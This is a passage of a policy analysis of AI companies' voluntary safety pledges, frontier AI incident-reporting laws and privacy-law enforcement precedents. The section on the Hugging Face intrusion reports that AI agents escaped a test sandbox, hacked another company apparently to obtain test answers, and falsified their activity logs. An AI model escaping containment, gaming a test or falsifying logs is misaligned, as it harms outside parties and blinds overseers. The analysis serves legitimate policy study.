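Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, while Apple, which had signed five months before the cutoff, met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged about 40%.

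Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) The study found evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, but found none for the other companies. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies got full marks because they didn't make audio or image models.

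The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, and seven outside experts then graded companies in six areas, with each expert covering only some areas. The index covers more than promises, and the experts judged companies against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators, so a C doesn't mean that a company kept a particular share of its promises.

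| Company | 2023 indicators met | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | Didn't sign | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Didn't sign | D− | D− |
| xAI | Didn't sign | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Didn't sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Didn't sign | F | F |

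Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. Such leanings could easily make the grades harsher but are less likely to explain the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had the three best scores in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a simpler method. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because both depend heavily on what companies publish.

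### What public documents can miss

Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, although most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. The low security score therefore partly reflects secrecy.

Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

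OpenAI had the highest score in that study. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A search of the company's own publications would probably never reveal this, but outside reviewers with access to internal information might find it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies hire such reviewers to check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. By May 2025 only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to these reviews. Access can change an assessment considerably, as when METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public.

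Neither set of scores shows what companies would have done without the commitments. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside the program, but Wang and colleagues graded only signatories. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway for marketing. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before it signed any commitments.

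### How companies revised their frameworks

Companies have both strengthened and weakened their frameworks since 2025. They have mainly weakened what they commit to do if they reach a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026. Future of Life Institute reviewers describe the new position as "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the same revision, it committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

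Anthropic had already loosened a smaller rule in May 2025. Eight days before announcing stronger security for a new model, it changed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", though it promised to announce any such change. Google DeepMind said in its 2024 safety framework that it would put a model on hold, or add other protections, if the model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols. That September it extended the framework to harmful manipulation, to models that might resist human control, and to models used only inside the company.

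According to the institute's reviewers, Meta has also retreated from its pause commitment, although it described threats in more detail and added provisions on loss of control.

Competition explains the changes to commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind better than SB 53 does, and it is the reason the companies gave. SB 53's penalty for broken promises may encourage developers to promise less. That could have influenced Anthropic's 2026 revision, which came weeks after the law took effect, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their changes months before California passed the law.

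A conditional promise can be sensible, because a developer that stops alone may lose its market without making anyone safer. But if four developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival launches without it, a fifth that promised nothing can release all four from their promises by launching without the safeguard. This is a realistic worry, since the institute's reviewers found that xAI's framework didn't connect its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. A promise that depends on rivals is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, although a company could avoid an open breach by changing its thresholds.

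Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

### The White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials kept the rules from the public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy.

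On September 29, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

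The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
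- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signed text contains no penalties or deadlines, and it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, which recreates the conflict of interest behind the privacy seals.

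The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could therefore still pass.

Basu reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and by early December he had published an essay on what AI legislation should contain. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops.

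CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration and the companies added dates on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. None of these dates has passed, so there is no record of compliance yet. If the companies meet the dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois begins to require audits.

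### The proposal to limit capabilities

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But they would slow or pause only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

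OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

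Such a limit would be much easier to check than a promise to avoid "severe" risk, provided that developers tested their models on the same text. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A developer at the limit could use that method to make a model better at hacking, for example, without changing its base model's perplexity.

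Anthropic nevertheless published its own figures and offered to collaborate. Competitors usually tell each other less than that, but a shared measurement is still far from an agreement to stop. Such an agreement would also need a way to deal with developers that passed a limit without permission and companies that never signed.

### What the commitments achieved

In the commitments' favor, companies began testing and disclosure before any law required them. Four companies had published a framework by September 2024 and twelve by May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53. Some might have published one anyway, but the Seoul deadline plausibly led many of them to publish by then. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly.

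Even the Midas Project found strengths in the early frameworks. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

The drafters of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice then had the frameworks to copy. When one company commits to an outside audit or a specific threshold, its competitors also find it harder to argue that a law requiring the same thing would be impractical. The Online Privacy Alliance's guidelines had a similar influence on the privacy seals, but Congress never turned the guidelines into a general law.

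Approaching legal deadlines seem to have helped too. The Future of Life Institute observes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, while four of them weakened their pause commitments over roughly the same period. US state frontier AI laws don't require a framework to include a pause commitment, so they haven't replaced the commitment that companies have retreated from most.

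## Does the law state a clear duty?

An enforcement body can penalize a company only if it can show what the law required the company to do. Some laws set out the duty in detail, and others leave much of it for a judge to decide. In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow explained when each approach works better.

### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, defines what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard leaves some of that to be decided afterwards. If the law bans driving at an "unreasonable" speed, a judge has to decide whether 50 mph was too fast in fog.

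A good rule takes legislators more work to write than a standard, because they have to think through the likely cases first. But a standard is more expensive to use, since every driver has to guess what a judge would think. Suppose a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard but saves $500 in legal advice and court time whenever someone has to work out what the law requires. The savings cover the extra cost after 2,000 such decisions. Kaplow therefore favors rules for conduct that is common and much the same from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

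Rules also allow some dangerous conduct and forbid some safe conduct. A speed limit can allow driving at 50 in fog but forbid driving at 60 on an empty road. Legislators can add a lower limit for fog, but each refinement makes the rule harder to write and to learn.

By this reasoning, a rule should govern requests to stop selling personal data, because websites receive them constantly. Frontier AI seems better suited to standards, since a handful of developers make a small number of big decisions each year. But Kaplow's comparison assumes that a court eventually decides what the standard requires. When the duty is to report an incident, the company itself first decides, usually in private, whether an event counts. If it decides that the event doesn't count, a court may never hear of it. Reporting duties therefore need clear wording even where incidents are rare.

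### Two browser signals

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track, a browser setting, in 2009. When the setting is on, the browser sends the code "DNT: 1" each time it requests a page. The FTC backed the idea in 2010, and the leading browsers offered the setting by the end of 2012.

No law required websites to obey the Do Not Track signal, and nobody settled what obeying it would mean. A working group at the W3C argued for years over the word "tracking". Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose ads, while privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the history. When Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default, advertisers refused to treat it as the user's choice. Yahoo stopped honoring the signal in 2014, and the working group closed in 2019. By then about 23% of American adults had turned the setting on, according to a survey by the search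 company DuckDuckGo, and nearly all websites ignored it.

California's 2013 law on Do Not Track only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by writing in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal, and many did.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works almost identically to Do Not Track, except that the browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" instead of "DNT: 1". But by then the California Consumer Privacy Act had given Californians a right to stop businesses from selling their data, and the attorney general's regulations required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request to opt out.

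The first big test was the case against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. Sephora let other companies put trackers on its website and got advertising and analytics services in return. The trackers could record, for example, that a shopper had put prenatal vitamins in her cart. The attorney general alleged that this exchange was a sale of data, that Sephora hadn't told customers about it, and that it had ignored Global Privacy Control signals. In August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and start honoring the signals.

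The duty to honor the signal was a rule, but it depended on the word "sale", which the CCPA defines to include exchanges for "other valuable consideration". That phrase is closer to a standard. A retailer could plausibly have thought that an exchange without money was not a sale, but the Sephora case made that position much harder to defend.

Compliance is far from complete. Katherine Hausladen, Sebastian Zimmeck and colleagues at Wesleyan University tested more than 11,000 websites from California between late 2023 and spring 2024. Among sites that used a common industry code to record opt-outs, only about 45% recorded one when the browser sent the signal. In 2025 Consumer Reports checked whether people who had opted out still saw ads for products they had looked at, and found such ads from 12 of 40 online retailers. Neither test directly shows whether a company sold the data, and some of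 the sites may have been too small for the CCPA to cover.

Still, a compliance rate of 45% is much higher than Do Not Track ever achieved with nearly the same technology. Legal force probably explains most of the difference. The narrower definition helped too, because "don't sell my data" is easier to carry out than "don't track me".

### Two lists of telephone numbers

The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, started a national opt-out list for telephone sales calls in 1985. Its members eventually had to use the list, but other telemarketers could ignore it. After more than 15 years, the list had fewer than 10 million numbers.

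The FTC opened its Do Not Call registry on June 27, 2003. People registered 10 million numbers in four days and more than 50 million by October. In September, a federal judge ruled that the FTC lacked authority for the registry. Two days later, Congress voted to grant it, by 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate.

The duty was very clear. Telemarketers had to download the list and stop calling the numbers on it, with exceptions for callers such as charities, political campaigns and companies the person had recently bought from. In a Harris Interactive poll in early 2004, 92% of people who had signed up said they were getting fewer sales calls. The White House later cited an average drop from 30 calls a month to six. These figures rely on people's memories, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain such a large change.

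Internet telephone services then made calling very cheap and let a small operation abroad place millions of recorded calls and display false numbers. In 2009 the FTC banned most recorded sales calls to anyone who hadn't agreed to them in writing, which made the duty even simpler. Complaints about unwanted calls still rose to about 7.1 million in fiscal year 2017.

The Do Not Call Registry worked on companies that could be identified but failed against callers nobody could find. People can sue over some unwanted calls, but that also requires finding the caller. Frontier developers are few and well known, which makes them much more like the telemarketers of 2003. A clear rule should work better on them than it does on robocallers. It would be less effective against someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and removes its safeguards.

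### Breach letters and bank notices

California's data breach law, in force since July 2003, set out fairly precisely when companies had to notify their customers. A company had to notify people if an unauthorized person had obtained their name together with, for instance, their Social Security number, unless the data was encrypted. The company didn't have to judge whether anyone would misuse the data.

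In late 2004 ChoicePoint, a data broker, discovered that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California law required it to. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Most states soon passed similar laws.

The states passed their laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft before and after each law. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. The effect is modest, but few privacy laws have any measured effect on harm. The true figure could be higher, because notification letters may prompt complaints from victims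 who otherwise wouldn't have complained, and because companies often notified customers in states without a law, as ChoicePoint did. It could be lower if states that passed laws early were also fighting identity theft in other ways.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required banks to send customers a "clear and conspicuous" notice about how they shared data, but it demanded little else. Mark Hochhauser, a readability consultant, examined 60 of the first notices in 2001 and found that they were written at a third- or fourth-year college reading level. In an American Bankers Association survey that year, only 36% of customers said they had read one. Customers who opted out still couldn't stop the bank from sharing their account records with its sister companies.

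In 2009 federal agencies removed much of the vagueness by issuing a standard form that banks could choose to use. Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur later used a computer to read 6,191 of these forms and found some banks that weren't offering opt-outs the law required. They could never have checked so many free-form notices. But the form didn't make the duty any more demanding, and they also found thousands of institutions that shared data without offering any opt-out, mostly legally.

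Parts of SB 53 have the same weakness. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill requires every frontier developer to publish information with a new model, including its release date, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. Anyone can check those items, but they reveal almost nothing about how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which are more useful, but the committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

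### What counts as an AI incident

SB 53's duty to report incidents is more ambitious. As the committee sets it out, a critical safety incident is any of four things:

- someone gets into a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
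- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" (this doesn't apply within an evaluation designed to elicit such deception)

The parts that depend on death or injury are close to pure rules. The deception part is a standard, because people can disagree about how much extra risk is material.

New York's law was broader at first. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The March 2026 amendments replaced this with California's wording, which Illinois also copied. The three states now differ mainly in their deadlines.

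The EU covers much more. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU counts a "serious cybersecurity breach" and violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives each kind of event its own deadline.

| Law | What makes losing control of a model reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
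| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A "serious cybersecurity breach", among other harms | 5 days for a breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harms |

"Serious" is a standard, so a European company has more to interpret than a Californian one. But the standard should also mean that the Commission hears about dangerous events in which nobody was hurt.

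### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. No person directed them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

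On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable.

This is plainly right for most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage anywhere near the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. Nobody had stolen a model's weights and hurt someone as a result.

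The deception part is harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in late August that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover this case, although KQED reports that it does. The answer then depends on whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents escaping, attacking another company and falsifying logs seems like good evidence that it did. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is very different from killing 50 people. Snow didn't explain how his office read this part of the definition, and he testified before the investigators' report came out.

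The hearing suggests that even legislators found the law confusing. In the transcript published by CalMatters, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had analyzed the bill, listed the requirements for a report as computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Her list mixes the test for which companies are covered with the test for what they must report. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report the incident if the model injured one person.

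Bauer-Kahan also thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all described break-ins by their models without a legal duty to do so. The point is fair, but companies choose what to disclose voluntarily. Mission Local reports that journalists later tied OpenAI to a hijacked German website, an incident from May that the company hadn't made public. OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

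SB 53 gives the state one other way it might learn of such problems. Large developers must send the emergency office, Cal OES, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the clause, quoted in full on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, lets a developer propose its own "reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months. A periodic summary of risks is also a poor substitute for a prompt report that a model has broken into another company.

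In November, the state sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws set broad standards, so they could cover an event that SB 53's more precise definition doesn't. But they apply only after someone has found out about the event, so they can't replace a duty to report it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. According to the California Legislature's later analysis, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down, assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. Outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers.

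The bill's definition of a reportable incident resembled New York's original one. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the hack, but the company could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

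It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The yearly audits were due to start in 2026, so an auditor might not have finished the first one by July. The bill also set a standard of "reasonable" safeguards, and OpenAI would have applied it to its own tests before any court had explained what was reasonable. The bill's supporters might answer that a company facing liability would have been more cautious.

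Most of the incident definition Governor Newsom signed applies only once someone has been hurt, although he had written in his veto message a year earlier that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. The Assembly committee records that amendments made to satisfy opponents narrowed "certain categories" of incidents to those that actually cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported before Newsom signed the bill that legislators had also weakened the duty to report hacking. That change seems to concern people who break into a developer's systems, so reversing it might not extend the duty to models that escape from those systems.

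### Attempts to close the gap

On August 21, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training and testing. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to watch for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. Whether the company had fought SB 53 is disputed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that its 2025 letter to Newsom asked for uniform rules and didn't name the bill.

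For this kind of event, OpenAI's wording is much better than SB 53's definition because an engineer could apply it without having to predict a catastrophe. But OpenAI described a duty to monitor, so unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in and still not have to report it to the state.

The legislative session ended ten days later. In September, Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set standards for auditors and create a register of them, but they don't require frontier developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists the session's main AI laws, and none of those it describes widens SB 53's definition of an incident.

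On September 4, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois acts asked the leading AI developers to negotiate a joint safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact wouldn't replace legislation, but that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. This is a striking concession from lawmakers behind three binding statutes, though none of them proposed repealing one.

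A better definition could borrow from the breach laws, which require a letter when data is lost, whether or not anyone misuses it. For example, a developer could have to report whenever its model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. Under that rule, OpenAI would have known it had to report the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as it traced the intrusion to its own test.

The likely number of reports under such a rule seems manageable, though the emergency office could object that it would receive too many trivial ones. When California's attorney general sued, he described the hack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News, and 80 reports in a year would be fewer than two a week. A narrow rule would still miss new kinds of accident, so legislators could add a standard for other events that reveal a serious loss of control. Developers would need to use judgment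 only in cases the rule didn't settle. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, also calls for California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

### The computing threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations is SB 53's most precise rule. A common approximation for the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion fragments would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion fragments it would need about 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer would be covered. The two models would be almost equally dangerous. Because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, the smaller one could cross the line after further training.

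A rule can be clear to a developer even when the public can't tell whom it binds, because the developer knows these numbers and outsiders usually have to estimate them. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put only three models above 10^26 operations, all made by xAI or OpenAI, and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic had published a framework for SB 53 even though none of its models was among the three. The estimates may be too low, or Anthropic may have been training a larger model, which is enough to bring a developer under the law.

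Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53 has the same problem. The EU addresses it by combining a rule with a standard. Its lower computing-power threshold applies automatically, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk. This makes the law less predictable for small developers, but the law doesn't depend on computing power remaining a good measure of danger.

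California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, then removed that power from the bill. They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027. When critics raised the Hugging Face hack, Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. But the department's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the hack.

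## Is there an agency able and willing to enforce?

A duty to report incidents or follow a safety plan has little force unless an agency can discover a breach and punish it. The agencies that enforce privacy or frontier AI laws differ mainly in four respects. Some can write binding rules to settle questions the legislature left open. Some can fine a company for its first offense, while others must wait for a second. They also differ in staff and budget, and in their independence from politicians who may want to protect a company.

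The table compares three privacy enforcers: the FTC, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020.

| Agency | Binding rules | Fine for a first offense | Staff and budget | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes under specific statutes such as COPPA; otherwise very slow | Usually not | About 1,300 staff and $426 million in fiscal 2024, covering competition as well as consumer protection | President Trump removed both Democratic members in 2025 |
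| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | No, only guidance | Yes, up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | About 250 staff and €28 million in 2024 | EU law protects it, but the Irish government appoints and funds it |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Yes | Yes, up to about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional or involving minors | A few dozen staff; at least $10 million a year | Four different authorities choose its five board members |

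### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC polices privacy mainly through a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. When a company breaks a promise in its privacy policy, the FTC can charge it with deception, and most companies settle by accepting a consent order. A typical order lasts 20 years, forbids further deception and requires the company to run a privacy program that outside assessors review. The FTC usually can't seek a fine unless the company later breaks the order, when the maximum is $53,088 per violation under the 2025 rates.

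In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order and paid no fine. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on what Facebook later put at up to 87 million users, and the FTC investigated whether Facebook had broken the order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, far more than any company had paid a privacy regulator before. That was less than five weeks of its 2018 revenue, and it came almost eight years after the first settlement. The commission approved the deal by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it shielded executives and left the company's business model unchanged.

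Where Congress has passed a more specific law, the FTC can seek penalties for a first offense. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million for breaking COPPA, although it was under no earlier order. This is good evidence that, as supporters of statutes often argue, the same agency can do much more with a specific law than with a general ban on deception.

The Supreme Court took away another of the FTC's tools in 2021. For about four decades the agency had asked federal courts to make dishonest companies give back their gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the justices ruled unanimously that the provision the FTC relied on allowed only injunctions, and erased a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek refunds, but in most cases it must first win an administrative case and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest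 or fraudulent. The ruling hurt fraud cases more than privacy cases, because people whose data a company misuses rarely lose a calculable sum.

The FTC also struggles to write general privacy rules. Since 1975, Congress has required the agency to take extra steps when it writes consumer-protection rules, and a single rule can take years. The FTC started work on a commercial surveillance rule in August 2022 and hadn't issued one when its leadership changed in January 2025.

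The FTC's staff is small for the size of the US economy. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked full time on privacy and data security. The UK's privacy regulator had about 500 people, in an economy roughly a seventh the size. For fiscal 2026 the FTC requested $384 million, less than before, and 1,100 staff.

Companies can also arrange their business to stay outside the laws that give the FTC more power. In an essay excerpted in *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?* (pogowasright.org, 2011), Chris Hoofnagle described data brokers that sold something very close to a credit report to the usual buyers of credit reports, while keeping much of their activity outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He also doubted that the FTC could police voluntary privacy codes.

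The FTC's independence has weakened. President Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025 without citing any of the grounds for removal in the agency's statute. That December, the remaining commissioners canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. They cited the administration's AI plan and said that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The legal objection may have been sound, since the original case had also divided the commission. But a developer can now reasonably expect the FTC's approach to AI to follow the president's.

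### Europe's data protection authorities

The GDPR gave national authorities the power to impose large fines for a first offense, which the FTC lacks. It also provides that when a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European office leads the investigation. This puts Ireland in charge of most cases against Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok and, since 2024, OpenAI.

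The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote. The system saves companies from facing 27 separate investigations, but it lets one small country's regulator hold up cases for the whole EU.

Other European data protection authorities have repeatedly pushed Ireland's regulator to be tougher. In 2021 it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but imposed €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, though it had originally proposed no fine. Max Schrems had first raised the issue in 2013, in a complaint that also brought down the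 EU-US Safe Harbor.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, GDPR fines totaled about €7.1 billion by January 2026, of which Ireland had imposed about €4 billion. Ireland had collected only about €20 million of that €4 billion. An Irish fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and companies have appealed most of the large ones.

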